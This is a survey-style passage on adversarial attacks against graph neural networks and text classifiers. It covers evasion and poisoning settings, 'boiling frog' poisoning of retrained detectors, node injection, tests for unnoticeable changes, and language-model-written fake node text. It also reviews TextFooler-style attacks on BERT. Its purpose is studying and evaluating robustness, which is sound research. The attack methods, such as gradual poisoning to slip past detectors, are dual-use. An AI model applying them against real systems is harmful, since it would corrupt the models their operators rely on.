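Many researchers have tested evasion in the transductive setting. They train a model on a clean graph, alter some edges and measure the model's accuracy on test nodes that were already in the graph during training. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, proved that a trivial defense defeats every such attack. The defender keeps a copy of the training graph $G$ and substitutes it for whatever graph the model receives later:

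$$\tilde{f}(G') = f(G)$$

The defended model $\tilde{f}$ makes the same predictions whatever the attacker does, so its error rate under attack equals its error rate on the clean graph. No model can have a worst-case error below its clean error, because the attacker can choose to change nothing. If $f$ has the lowest possible clean error, then $\tilde{f}$ also has the lowest possible error under attack. For Cora, the defender would only need to store 5,278 edges and the features of 2,708 papers.

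Nobody would publish this as a serious defense, but Gosch and colleagues found that an existing method benefited from something similar. The method was adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model at each step of training and trains it on the altered graph. Earlier researchers had combined this with self-training, which has two stages:

1. A first model learns from the labelled nodes and predicts a class for every other node.
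2. A second model trains on all the nodes, using the first model's predictions as if they were real labels.

The first model's predictions on the clean graph include the test nodes, so the second model can learn these predictions before any attack. When Gosch and colleagues tested self-training and adversarial training separately on a GCN, most of the gain in robustness came from self-training. Adversarial training alone sometimes made the model less robust.

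They then trained a more flexible model, GPRGNN, which learns how much weight to give neighbours at each distance. With self-training and a very strong simulated attacker, its accuracy on Cora stayed almost constant however many edges they changed. The model had learned to ignore the edges and match each paper's own features to the answer it had seen in training. Gosch and colleagues list eight earlier studies of adversarial training for GNNs, all of which used the transductive setting, so it is hard to know how much of their reported robustness would carry over to new nodes.

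Gosch and colleagues recommend inductive tests. They removed 10% of each graph's nodes for testing and put them back only after training, so the model could not memorize answers for them. On Cora, an attack with a budget of 25% (of half the test nodes' total link count) reduced a standard GCN's accuracy from 79.9% to 47.9%, but reduced an adversarially trained GPRGNN's accuracy only from 82.4% to 70.0%. Adversarial training can therefore help with unseen nodes, even though the earlier experiments were poor evidence for it.

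The memorisation argument applies only to evasion, since a victim of poisoning has no clean graph to remember. It also assumes that the operator can safely ignore every change to the graph, in which case the operator could store the predictions and stop running the model. Gosch and colleagues argue that evasion matters most where a graph also changes for innocent reasons and the model must account for those changes.

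### The case for inductive evasion

Researchers who study node injection, in which the attacker adds new nodes without changing existing ones, have made a broader case for the inductive setting. In this setting, the defender trains on trusted data, and the attacker may interfere only when new nodes arrive afterward, without altering the original training graph. Zheng and colleagues built their benchmark around this setting, and *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) adopted the same rules.

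Zheng and colleagues consider this the most common situation in practice, because operators usually train a model and then deploy it without publishing the details. They also found a flaw in the 2020 KDD Cup contest, where competitors injected nodes into a large academic graph. The test nodes were available during training, so a defender could memorise the genuine nodes and recognise the rest as injected.

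Their argument against poisoning is a dilemma. Researchers usually require a poisoned graph to resemble the original closely, so that the defender won't notice the attack. A defender who has the original graph can train on it and ignore the poisoned one. Without the original, the defender can't compare the two graphs, so the attacker has little reason to keep them similar.

Chen and colleagues add that a defender may get no warning from the training process. They replaced Cora's labels with random ones and trained a two-layer GCN for 1,000 rounds. It still reached nearly 100% accuracy on its training nodes, so a defender who looks only at training accuracy could miss even very heavy poisoning. In an evasion attack, by contrast, the defender has a clean training graph and can check whether incoming data look different from it.

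These arguments show that the usual limits on poisoning attacks are poorly justified, but poisoning may still be important. A defender with no clean copy and no warning from training seems to be in more danger than one who has both. Chen and colleagues reply that real operators are unlikely to train on heavily poisoned data. That is plausible for a graph with random labels, but less so when an attacker has altered a few percent of the edges.

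The inductive setting also depends on trusted training data, which can go out of date. Chen and colleagues give the example of an academic network that grows daily as researchers publish new papers. A model trained once could classify these papers for a while, but its operator would probably want to retrain it as vocabulary and topics changed. The new training graph would then include papers and citations that anyone could have added.

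### Retraining and the boiling frog

Security software and industrial plants provide the clearest evidence that operators retrain models on data attackers can influence. According to Vassilev and colleagues, operators often retrain detectors for industrial control systems on data from normal operation, because the readings drift over time. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) shows how an attacker can exploit this retraining to make a detector accept a false water level. The attacker has to introduce the false readings gradually to avoid an alert, and has to do so several times if they don't know the retraining schedule.

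Huang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the backbone traffic detector. They call the attack "boiling frog" poisoning, after the folk tale that one can boil a frog by heating the water slowly. Each week, the operator retrains the detector on the previous week's traffic, after removing everything that the current detector flagged:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \text{Train}\big(\{x \in D'_t : \text{the detector with parameters } \theta_t \text{ does not flag } x\}\big)$$

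Here $D'_t$ is the traffic in week $t$, including any junk the attacker added. The junk has to get past this week's detector before it can influence next week's, so the same junk is first an evasion attack and then a poisoning attack.

An attacker can avoid detection by going slowly. Suppose a simplified detector flags traffic that is more than 20% above the previous week's average. If the attacker doubles the traffic at once, this sets off an alarm and the operator discards the data. Raising the traffic by 15% a week instead doubles it after five weeks without ever reaching the limit.

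In the experiment, the attacker could see traffic only at the point of entry and increased the junk by a fixed factor each week. At the end, the attacker stopped adding junk and launched the flooding attack. Huang and colleagues tried four growth rates over periods of up to 20 weeks:

| Weekly growth factor | Junk after 10 increases, relative to the start | Junk after 20 increases | Effect on missed floods |
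|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | Large rise only after many weeks |
| 1.02 | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | Large rise only after many weeks |
| 1.05 | 1.6 times | 2.7 times | Large rise within a few weeks |
| 1.15 | 4.0 times | 16.4 times | Large rise within a few weeks |

The slower schedules are harder to notice. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* reports that boiling-frog attacks need much less junk traffic and take only moderately longer. An experiment with a single round of training would miss these attacks and could make the detector look safer than it is.

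Retraining can also favour an attacker when the people who label the data overlook some kinds of error. Huang and colleagues note that SpamBayes users are likely to notice spam in their inbox and mark it for retraining, but less likely to notice legitimate mail that the filter has hidden. The victim of a dictionary attack may therefore correct few of the mistakes the attack caused.

One defense is to keep all the old data. Consider a detector that accepts any point within a distance $R$ of the average of its past data. An attacker who wants to move the average as fast as possible places each new point at the edge of the accepted region. If the detector already has $n$ points, the next one moves the average by $R/(n+1)$, and each later point moves it less. To move the average by $k$ times $R$, the attacker needs about

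$$n\,(e^{k} - 1)$$

points. With 1,000 points of old data, that is about 1,700 points to move it by $R$ and 19,000 to move it by $3R$. This exponential growth matches a result that Huang and colleagues report from their earlier work. The drawback is that honest changes also have less and less effect, so the detector adapts slowly to normal drift.

Another defense is to stop retraining when false alarms increase. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) proves a limit on how far poisoning can move a detector of this kind. The limit depends on the attacker's share of the traffic and on the highest false alarm rate the operator tolerates.

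False alarms can help the attacker shift the detector's average further. Suppose the detector uses only the latest week's data, ordinary traffic stays centred on zero, and the attacker supplies a share $\nu$ of the points. Ordinary traffic pulls the average back, so it stops moving at $\nu R/(1-\nu)$, which is about $0.11R$ for a share of 10%. If the detector starts to flag ordinary traffic, the operator removes that traffic from the training data and the pull weakens. Halting the updates at this point prevents the attacker from going further, but it also stops the detector from adapting to legitimate changes in traffic.

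### Graphs that keep growing

A growing graph combines the transductive overlap with periodic retraining. Let $s$ be the date on which the operator last trained the model and $t$ the date of a prediction. The model's output for node $u$ is then

$$f_{\theta^*(G'_s)}(G'_t)_u$$

where $G'_s$ and $G'_t$ are the graph on those two dates, including the attacker's changes. If a change dates from before $s$ and is still there at $t$, it is in both graphs. A change made after $s$ affects only the second. The transductive poisoning formula is the special case in which $s$ and $t$ are the same, and pure evasion is the case in which $G'_s$ is clean.

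Suppose an operator retrains a model on the first of every month, and an attacker adds a false citation on 10 March. The citation is an evasion attack on the model in use that month. If nobody removes it, it becomes part of the training graph on 1 April, even if the attacker has lost interest by then.

The operator could get only partial protection here by keeping a copy of the graph from the last training date and examining later edges more carefully. The copy would include any false edges that arrived before that date, and it would contain no edges for nodes that arrived after it.

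Changes to the graph after the attack also make the attacker's task harder. The evasion and poisoning formulas both assume that the attacker starts from a known graph $G$ and is the last to change it. On a growing graph, an attacker who acts early would have to predict which honest edges will appear later. In the earlier example of a paper with three neighbours, one false edge raised the average for a word from 0 to 0.2. If six more papers without that word link to it before the model makes its prediction, the average falls to 1/11, or about 0.09. An attacker who wants to affect one prediction should therefore add the edge as late as possible. If the attacker also wants to influence training, they have to act before the next training date and accept that later edges will weaken the effect.

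## What the attacker can change in a graph

An attacker can add a false edge to a graph only if they have the access to do so. For example, someone with a single social network account can edit their own profile and follow other people, but can't delete a stranger's friendships.

### Insertion and alteration

In 2011, Huang and colleagues distinguished attackers who insert a few data points of their own from attackers who slightly alter many existing points. On a graph, the first kind of attacker uses node injection, which means adding new nodes and choosing their features and edges. The second kind uses graph modification, which means adding or removing edges between existing nodes or changing those nodes' features.

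The two pairs of terms don't match exactly. Adding an email doesn't change any other email, but adding a node with an edge to an existing node changes the existing node's averaged features. Huang and colleagues also count replacing existing data points as insertion. By that definition, a fraudster who takes over five accounts and rewrites them is inserting data, though graph researchers would call it modification.

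Even an attacker who inserts a data point doesn't control everything about it. Huang and colleagues point out that a spammer decides what an email says but can't fully determine its route or arrival time. Similarly, someone who opens a fake account can write its profile but can't backdate it or make strangers follow it.

Zheng and colleagues consider injection more realistic than modification, because an attacker needs authority over existing nodes to modify them. Chen and colleagues proved that, against a simplified GNN without nonlinear functions or defenses, injection can do at least as much damage as modification with an equal or smaller budget. Instead of adding an edge between nodes $u$ and $v$ to change the prediction for $u$, an attacker can create a node $w$, link it to both, and choose its features so that the prediction changes by the same amount. They can then adjust the features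 further to do more harm. The comparison somewhat favours injection, because a new node with all its features and several edges uses one unit of budget, the same as a single edge between existing nodes.

### Budgets for edges, features and nodes

Zügner and colleagues gave their attacker a total budget for features and edges together:

$$\sum_{u}\sum_{i} |X_{ui} - X'_{ui}| + \sum_{u<v} |A_{uv} - A'_{uv}| \le \Delta$$

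As before, $A'$ and $X'$ are the altered adjacency and feature matrices. All entries are 0 or 1, so each changed feature or edge adds 1 to the total. The condition $u<v$ prevents an undirected edge from counting twice.

A per-node budget instead limits the number of edges that can change at each node $u$:

$$\sum_{v} |A_{uv} - A'_{uv}| \le \Delta_u$$

Under the usual budget for node injection, the attacker may add at most Δ nodes, each with at most $b$ edges and with feature values between the lowest and highest in the original graph.

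These budgets can allow very different attacks. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) set the total budget for evasion at 5% of a graph's edges. For Cora, that would be 263 edges, or about one changed edge for every ten papers. A total budget also lets the attacker concentrate these changes on a few papers. Since an average paper in Cora has 3.9 neighbours, the attacker could use all 263 to cut about 67 papers off completely.

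For attacks on a single node, Mujkanovic and colleagues allowed as many changes as the node has neighbours. Zügner and colleagues allowed two more than that. They raised the limit with the number of neighbours because nodes with many neighbours are harder to attack. Under this limit, their method Nettack reduced accuracy from 87.8% to 0.3% on nodes with one to five neighbours, and from 100% to 5% on nodes with at least 100. The limit was at most seven changes for a node in the first group and at least 102 for a node in the second, so the similar results don't show that the two groups are equally vulnerable.

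### Attacking a node through its neighbours

An attacker may not have access to the node they want the model to misclassify. Zügner and colleagues therefore separate the target $v_0$ from a set $\mathcal{A}$ of nodes that the attacker controls:

$$X'_{ui} \neq X_{ui} \Rightarrow u \in \mathcal{A}, \qquad A'_{uv} \neq A_{uv} \Rightarrow u \in \mathcal{A} \text{ or } v \in \mathcal{A}$$

The attacker can change features only at nodes in $\mathcal{A}$, and can change an edge only if at least one of its ends is in $\mathcal{A}$. The set $\mathcal{A}$ contains only the target in a direct attack and only other nodes in an influencer attack.

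The Nettack paper compared direct and influencer attacks on Cora-ML, a version of the Cora citation network with 2,810 papers, and retrained a GCN after each attack. Before any attack, the GCN classified 90% of the target papers correctly. Nettack's direct attacks reduced this to 1%, but its influencer attacks, made through five of the target's neighbours, only reduced it to 67%. Linking the target to random papers on other topics reduced it to 61%. In this experiment, access to the target's own edges therefore mattered more than a good method of choosing changes.

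### A worked example

Suppose a model gives each node a score equal to the mean of its own value and its neighbours' values. The model predicts class A if the score is positive and class B if it is negative. The table shows what happens to two nodes that each have a value of 0.5 and that the model initially classifies correctly as class A.

| Neighbours | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One +1, one −1 | None | (0.5 + 1 − 1)/3 = 0.167 |
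| One +1, one −1 | Add one −1 neighbour | (0.5 + 1 − 2)/4 = −0.125 |
| One +1, one −1 | Remove the +1 neighbour | (0.5 − 1)/2 = −0.25 |
| Six +1, four −1 | None | (0.5 + 6 − 4)/11 = 0.227 |
| Six +1, four −1 | Add two −1 neighbours | (0.5 + 6 − 6)/13 = 0.038 |
| Six +1, four −1 | Add three −1 neighbours | (0.5 + 6 − 7)/14 = −0.036 |

Only the sum in the brackets determines the class. Adding a −1 neighbour and removing a +1 neighbour both lower the sum by 1, so any three such changes are enough to change the second node's class. A per-node budget of two changes would protect the second node but not the first. An attacker with a total budget of three changes could get three nodes like the first misclassified, or one like the second.

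Injecting a node can achieve the same result with fewer changes. If values elsewhere in the graph range from −3 to 3, the attacker may give a new node a value of −3. Linking this node to the second target changes the target's score to (0.5 + 6 − 4 − 3)/12 = −0.042, so one new node achieves what otherwise takes three edges.

In an influencer attack on the first node, an attacker who controls the +1 neighbour could lower that neighbour's value to 0, which would reduce the first node's score to (0.5 + 0 − 1)/3 = −0.167. An attacker who can only change edges that aren't connected to the target can't affect the target's score in this one-layer model.

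With a second round of averaging, an attacker who cannot change the first node's own edges can succeed, but needs more changes. Suppose the node's two neighbours have no other links, so its score after two rounds is 0.222. Removing its +1 neighbour is still enough to make the score negative. Without access to the node's own edges, the attacker could link the +1 neighbour to a −1 node, which reduces the score to 0.028, and then to a second −1 node, which reduces it to −0.069.

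### Who controls an edge

The worked example treats adding and removing an edge as equally easy. On most networks they aren't, and different people can do each.

| Network | Who can add an edge | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | The author of the citing paper | Normally nobody after publication |
| Followers | The follower | The follower, or the other person by blocking them |
| Friendships | Both people together | Either person |
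| Payments | The payer | Nobody, though a refund adds an edge in the other direction |

Zügner and colleagues require the attacker to control only one end of an edge. This condition fits citation and follower networks fairly well, at least for new edges, but it gives the attacker too much power on a friendship network, where the other person has to accept. If 30% of strangers accept a friend request, an attacker who needs three new links has to send about ten requests, and the operator may notice the seven that fail. An attacker with several fake accounts can avoid this problem by linking them to one another, but those links don't reach anybody else.

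In a payment network, a fraudster can send a small sum to an honest shop, which creates an edge without the shop's consent. But the fraudster can't erase an earlier payment to an accomplice. Attacks that only delete edges, such as those Dai and colleagues tested, would therefore be impossible there, though they could work on a friendship network.

The effect of a payment also depends on which edge direction the model uses. If the model averages over the accounts that sent money to a shop, the fraudster's payment changes the shop's score. If it averages only over the accounts that the shop has paid, the payment has no direct effect, and the fraudster needs to get money from the shop, for example by asking for a refund. A budget that only counts changed edges treats all these cases alike, so the set of permitted changes has to distinguish them.

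### Tests for unnoticeable changes

People can usually see whether two pictures show the same thing, but they can't check a graph with thousands of nodes by eye. Zügner and colleagues therefore argued that a budget is not enough and that an altered graph should also share certain statistics with the original. Their attack, Nettack, picks changes one at a time and skips any that fail either of two tests.

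The first test concerns the degree distribution. A node's degree is its number of neighbours, and in many real networks the share of nodes with degree $x$ is roughly proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$, which is a power law. The test estimates α for a graph $G$ as

$$\alpha_G \approx 1 + \frac{n}{\sum_{k \in \mathcal{D}_G} \ln\big(k / (k_{\min} - 0.5)\big)}$$

where $\mathcal{D}_G$ lists the degree $k$ of every node with at least $k_{\min}$ neighbours, and $n$ is the number of nodes on that list. It then compares the original graph $G$ with the altered graph $G'$:

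$$\Lambda = 2\big[\, l(\mathcal{D}_G) + l(\mathcal{D}_{G'}) - l(\mathcal{D}_G \cup \mathcal{D}_{G'}) \,\big]$$

Here $l$ is the log-likelihood of a list of degrees under the power law that fits it best. Λ is large if two separate power laws fit the graphs' degrees much better than a shared one. Nettack only accepts changes that keep Λ below about 0.004. This limit is strict, since Λ would exceed it 95% of the time even for two lists of degrees drawn from the same power law.

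An attacker can get around the constraint on the degree distribution, even though it is strict. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues point out in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) that swapping the ends of pairs of edges can rewire a whole graph without changing its degree distribution. For example, edges $a$–$b$ and $c$–$d$ become $a$–$d$ and $c$–$b$. Each node still has the same number of neighbours, so Λ is exactly 0. If a swap replaces the first example node's +1 neighbour with a −1 neighbour, the node's score falls from 0.167 to −0.5.

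The second test concerns features, such as the words in a paper. It stops the attacker from adding a word that would look out of place. Let $S_u$ be the set of words already in paper $u$. Let $E_{ij}$ be 1 if words $i$ and $j$ have appeared together in some paper and 0 otherwise, and let $d_j$ be the number of words that have appeared with word $j$. The attacker may add word $i$ only if

$$\frac{1}{|S_u|} \sum_{j \in S_u} \frac{E_{ij}}{d_j} > \sigma$$

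Zügner and colleagues set σ to half the highest value the left side could reach for that paper. Suppose a paper contains "bayesian", which has appeared with 10 other words, and "approach", which has appeared with 100. The highest possible value is (1/10 + 1/100)/2 = 0.055, so σ is 0.0275. A new word that has appeared only with "bayesian" scores 0.05 and passes, while one that has appeared only with "approach" scores 0.005 and fails, because almost any word can appear with "approach".

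Without the test, Nettack's most frequent changes to Cora-ML papers on neural networks included the word "david", which no paper in that class had used. With the test, they included "probabilistic", "bayesian" and "inference". The attack still succeeded under both tests.

In *Intruding with Words*, Lei, Hu and colleagues (2024) left out a co-occurrence constraint because so many pairs of words had appeared together that the constraint was ineffective in practice. If a new word has appeared at least once with every word in the paper, the left side of the formula reaches its highest possible value and the word always passes.

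### Homophily and the defender's view

Injected nodes can pass a degree test and still stand out because they differ from their neighbours. Chen and colleagues showed that as the attacker adjusts a new node's features to do more damage, the node becomes less similar to its target. A defender can then undo most of the attack by removing edges between dissimilar nodes.

They proposed a constraint based on homophily. The attacker doesn't know every node's label, so they measured homophily by features:

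$$h_u = \operatorname{sim}\Big( \sum_{j \in N(u)} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_j d_u}} X_j,\; X_u \Big)$$

The homophily $h_u$ of a node $u$ is the similarity between its features and a weighted sum of its neighbours' features. An attack is "homophily unnoticeable" if the distribution of $h_u$ over the graph shifts by no more than a set amount. Enforcing this limit strictly could delete all the injected edges, so Chen and colleagues added the injected nodes' average homophily to the attacker's objective, with a weight λ. The attacker then gives up some damage to make the new nodes resemble their neighbours.

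The table shows the accuracy of the best defense of this kind on Cora. Without an attack it was 85.74%.

| Injection attack | Without the homophily term | With the homophily term |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.08% | 52.60% |
| TDGIA | 83.44% | 56.95% |
| ATDGIA | 83.07% | 42.18% |

A plain neural network that ignored the edges scored 61.75%, so the defender would have done better to use it in all three cases. But the attacks did much less damage to models that combined several defenses. The best of these still scored 76.87% against ATDGIA with the homophily term. The homophily term made the attacks slightly weaker against undefended models.

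Zheng and colleagues doubt that researchers should fix a definition of unnoticeability in advance. A defender who notices an odd degree distribution still doesn't know which nodes or edges are false, whereas a filter based on feature similarity can act on individual edges. They recommend judging unnoticeability from the defender's point of view. Their benchmark therefore sets only basic limits, such as the number of new nodes, and leaves attackers to add constraints as defenders find new ways to detect attacks.

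This seems right for detection. The homophily constraint matters because defenders filter by similarity, while few would look for a small shift in α. But the definition depends on the defense. Mujkanovic and colleagues note that an attacker who knows of a filter can restrict the search to edges that pass it, so another defense may easily detect an attack designed for the first. An attack that a defender doesn't notice may also change the node's true class.

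### When a permitted change alters the true class

In the worked example, adding one edge changes the first node's predicted class from A to B. The example assumes that this is a mistake, but the new neighbour might be good evidence that the node belongs in class B. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues tested how often this happens on artificial graphs, where they could calculate the most likely class exactly.

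Each graph had 1,000 nodes in two classes. Two nodes had a 0.63% chance of a link if they were in the same class and a 0.15% chance otherwise, so a link was 4.2 times as likely between two nodes of the same class. These probabilities give about the same numbers of links per node as in Cora.

If we ignore node features and the weak evidence from missing links, a new node with three class A neighbours and one class B neighbour has odds of $4.2^{3-1}$, or about 18 to 1, of belonging to class A. If an attacker adds three class B neighbours, the odds become $4.2^{3-4}$, or about 4 to 1 in favour of class B, so the best possible classifier would change its answer.

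The table gives the percentage of test nodes whose most likely class changed after they gained links to nodes of the other class. The columns differ in how much the features reveal about a node's class, measured by how often the best classifier would be right from the features alone.

| Changes allowed per node | 68.4% right from features | 92.6% right from features | 99.3% right from features |
|---|---|---|---|
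| 1 | 9.1% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 25.7% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 66.6% | 25.7% | 3.4% |
| Same as the node's degree | 55.4% | 21.9% | 3.2% |
| Degree plus two | 99.4% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

Nettack's budget, in the last row, lets an attacker change the most likely class of almost every node if the features are only moderately informative. A model's prediction for such a node should change too. Most experiments would count a model that keeps its old prediction as robust, but Gosch, Sturm and colleagues call it "over-robust". On artificial graphs with less informative features, they attributed 30.3% of a GCN's measured robustness to over-robustness. The figure fell to 20.9% when they combined the GCN with label propagation, which spreads the known labels along the edges.

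It is debatable whether the true class changes in these experiments. The artificial model draws each node's class before its links, so the attacker's new links change which class the evidence best supports but not the class that the model drew. Similarly, a Cora paper on neural networks is still about neural networks after someone adds three false citations to the database. But if an operator defines a class by connections, as with membership of a social circle, enough new links could change the true class.

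In either case, a large budget makes a poor test, because no classifier can be expected to identify the right class when the evidence points to another. The result is less certain for real graphs, because nobody can calculate the most likely class exactly. On Cora-ML, a deliberately weak attack typically needed more than ten new edges to change a GCN's prediction for a paper with one neighbour. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues suspect that the most resistant predictions are over-robust. On artificial graphs, they found that correcting for changes of class rarely affected the ranking of models when the attack was strong, so older comparisons that used strong attacks may still be useful.

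### Graphs whose nodes carry text

The nodes of many graphs come with text, such as abstracts, product reviews or user profiles. The operator converts each text to a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives the embedding to a GNN. In most research on node injection, the attacker can choose these numbers directly. A real attacker has to upload a fake paper or write a fake profile, and may not know how the operator will convert the text.

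Lei and colleagues tested three ways to produce actual text for injected nodes, using the Cora dataset. The table gives the lowest accuracy they report for a GCN with each method. Without an attack, the GCN's accuracy was about 87%.

| What the attacker injects | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|
| Numbers with no text behind them | 31% |
| Text reconstructed from harmful numbers | 66% |
| Text that a language model writes from a general instruction | 81% |
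| Text that a language model writes around chosen words | About 48% |

The first method that produces real text starts with a list of numbers that would harm the GNN and uses a program to turn it back into words. Few such lists correspond to sensible text, so the resulting text is incoherent and loses much of the harmful effect. In the second method, a language model writes text likely to confuse the GNN, such as a paper that claims to combine rule learning, neural networks and probabilistic methods. This text is readable but does little damage.

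The third method works with a simpler embedding that only records which of 500 words appear. The attacker works out which words each fake paper should contain, and a language model writes a text that includes them and avoids the rest. Lei and colleagues used this case to show what readability costs. Suppose the target's text uses $k$ words from the list and the fake text may use $m$. If the two must have a cosine similarity above $c$, the largest number of misleading words is

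$$b_{\max} = \max\big(\lfloor m - c\sqrt{mk} \rfloor,\, 0\big)$$

For $k = 20$ and $c = 0.5$, a fake text with 10 listed words can include 2 misleading ones, while a text with 30 can include 17. An attacker who only chooses numbers can therefore pass the similarity test by using more words, but one who has to write a short, readable text can't keep adding them. The language model left out more of the required words as the list grew. The attack on Cora worked best with about 10% of the vocabulary, or 50 words.

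The defender can also change the embedding after the attacker has uploaded the text. When Lei and colleagues switched to an embedding from a pretrained language model, the GCN's accuracy under the chosen-words attack rose from about 48% to 78%. The defender can also replace the GCN with a language model that classifies the papers directly. A model given each paper and some of its neighbours was 78.6% accurate before this attack and 74.8% after it. If an attack did more damage, the defender could give the model only the paper to be classified and still get 67.9% accuracy.

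Newer attacks use language models more heavily. *Navigating the Black Box* (2025) describes one that writes text on a plausible topic but unlike the text of the target's neighbours. It relies much less on a surrogate model. *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026) presents BadGraph, which changes both text and edges. In one test on a GCN, changing text alone reduced accuracy from 85.5% to 84.2%, changing edges alone reduced it to 78.7%, and changing both reduced it to 71.3%, a larger drop than the other two combined.

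*Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) tested GNNs that take embeddings from language models as input. There too, poisoning the training texts did less harm than poisoning the edges, and in several cases it improved accuracy.

The order reverses if a language model makes the final prediction. In *ZeroGAR*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models that classify nodes in a new graph without training on it. Some predict with a GNN, and others give a language model the node's text and a description or encoding of its neighbourhood. The table shows the average fall in accuracy, as a percentage of the accuracy before the attack.

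| Type of model | Changed edges | Rewritten text |
|---|---|---|
| GNN makes the prediction | 18.4% | 8.3% |
| Language model reads a description of the graph | 3.1% | 21.2% |
| Language model reads an encoding of the graph | 2.5% | 20.3% |

The two attacks had different budgets, so comparisons between their columns need caution. The edge attack could change 1 to 30 edges per target, depending on the graph, while the text attack replaced the text of 10% to 40% of the test nodes. Comparing models within a column is safer and suggests that a language model relies mostly on the node's own text and can ignore false neighbours.

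With the text attack, too, the true label may change. Zhang, Wang and colleagues asked a language model to rewrite each text so that its predicted class would change, while keeping a similar length and fluency. Those limits allow the text's subject to change. If a rewritten abstract on neural networks now describes work on genetic algorithms, the classifier may be right to move it to the other class.

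## What the attacker can change in text, programs and tables

An attacker who rewrites the text on a graph's nodes may change what the text is about, and the same problem arises for all models that take symbols as input. On graphs, researchers often limit the attacker only by the number of changed edges, as Mujkanovic and colleagues did. The nearest equivalent for text is edit distance, the number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. It is easy to calculate but a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed.

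*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) compares two edits to the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Replacing "summer" with "winter" takes four character changes and alters the meaning. The other edit spells "summer" as "5umm3r" and fills "compare" with extra characters, which takes nine changes, but people can still read the line. A limit of five changes would allow the first edit and forbid the second.

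Counting edits is an even worse way to measure how much a program has changed. Replacing "<" with ">" can reverse a program's decision, while thousands of added instructions have no effect if the program never runs them.

### The four parts of a text attack

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, present a software library that rebuilds 16 published attacks on language models from four kinds of parts:

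- a goal function, which determines whether the attack has succeeded
- constraints, which determine whether an altered text is acceptable
- a transformation, which generates possible changes
- a search method, which chooses the changes to try

For a model $F$ and an original text $x$, the attack needs an altered text $x'$ that satisfies

$$G(F, x') = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad C_i(x, x') = 1 \ \text{ for every } i$$

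where $G$ is the goal function and each $C_i$ is a constraint. A value of 1 means yes. The table shows how TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with synonyms, fits this scheme.

| Part | TextFooler |
|---|---|
| Goal function | The model predicts any wrong class |
| Constraints | The new word has a similar meaning and the same part of speech, the whole text stays similar, and common words such as "the" stay as they are |
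| Transformation | Swap a word for one of its neighbours in a space of word embeddings |
| Search method | Rank the words by their importance to the prediction and replace them in that order |

These embeddings place synonyms close together and antonyms far apart. In one example, TextFooler changed "Perfect performance by the actor" to "Spotless performance by the actor". A sentiment classifier built on the language model BERT went from 99% confidence that the review was positive to 100% confidence that it was negative.

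Researchers can replace one part of an attack and keep the rest. To use TextFooler against a translation system, they only have to write a new goal function. Transformations and constraints are harder to separate. PWWS, for example, takes its synonyms from the WordNet dictionary and has no separate check on meaning, so it preserves the meaning only if those synonyms fit the sentence.

The scheme covers most of a threat model. The goal function expresses the attacker's goal, and the transformation and constraints together define Φ, the set of altered inputs in Biggio and Roli's formula. The scheme has no component for the attacker's knowledge, so readers have to infer it from the other components. For example, HotFlip uses gradients to choose replacement words, so its attacker must have access to the model's parameters.

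### Whether the altered text means the same

TextFooler measures similarity with automatic scores, and a text can pass these without keeping its meaning. In the re-evaluation study, Morris and colleagues compared such scores with human judgements. They sorted the constraints on altered text into four kinds: those requiring it to keep its meaning, remain grammatical, overlap with the original, and avoid suspicion. An attacker may not need all four. A plagiarist has to submit grammatical sentences, but people who download a pirated document don't mind obvious alterations.

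Morris and colleagues then tested TextFooler and GeneticAttack, the method from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018). The 2018 paper had reported a study in which people found the altered texts similar to the originals. They think similarity is the wrong thing to ask about, because two sentences that differ by only a few words can seem similar even if their meanings differ. They asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and set 4 as the passing score. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70.

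One of TextFooler's changes turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier changed its prediction from positive to negative, which seems reasonable. A grammar checker found more errors after the attack than before in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's. People could tell TextFooler's sentences from real ones 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

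Morris and colleagues then made TextFooler stricter by adding the grammar checker and raising the required similarity of words and whole texts to levels that matched human judgement. The table shows the percentage of attacks on BERT that succeeded.

| Dataset | Original limits | Stricter limits |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR (single sentences from film reviews) | 86.6% | 10.6% |
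| SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI (the same task with more varied text) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The average rating for meaning rose to between 3.94 and 4.18 on the three review datasets. Most of the fall in success came from the limit on word similarity. Removing that limit raised the success rate on MR from 10.6% to 52.9%, while removing the grammar checker raised it only to 11.6%.

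The study also found that TextFooler's published success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's because its constraints were looser. Under the same strict constraints, GeneticAttack's search succeeded slightly more often on MR, 12.0% of the time against 10.6%, though it needed about 4,430 queries per text compared with TextFooler's 27.

Strict similarity scores probably also reject some good paraphrases, and an attacker can rewrite a whole sentence instead of swapping words, so it would be too generous to conclude that BERT withstands nearly all attacks that preserve meaning. But the original success rates of 85% and above clearly included many texts whose meaning the attack had changed.

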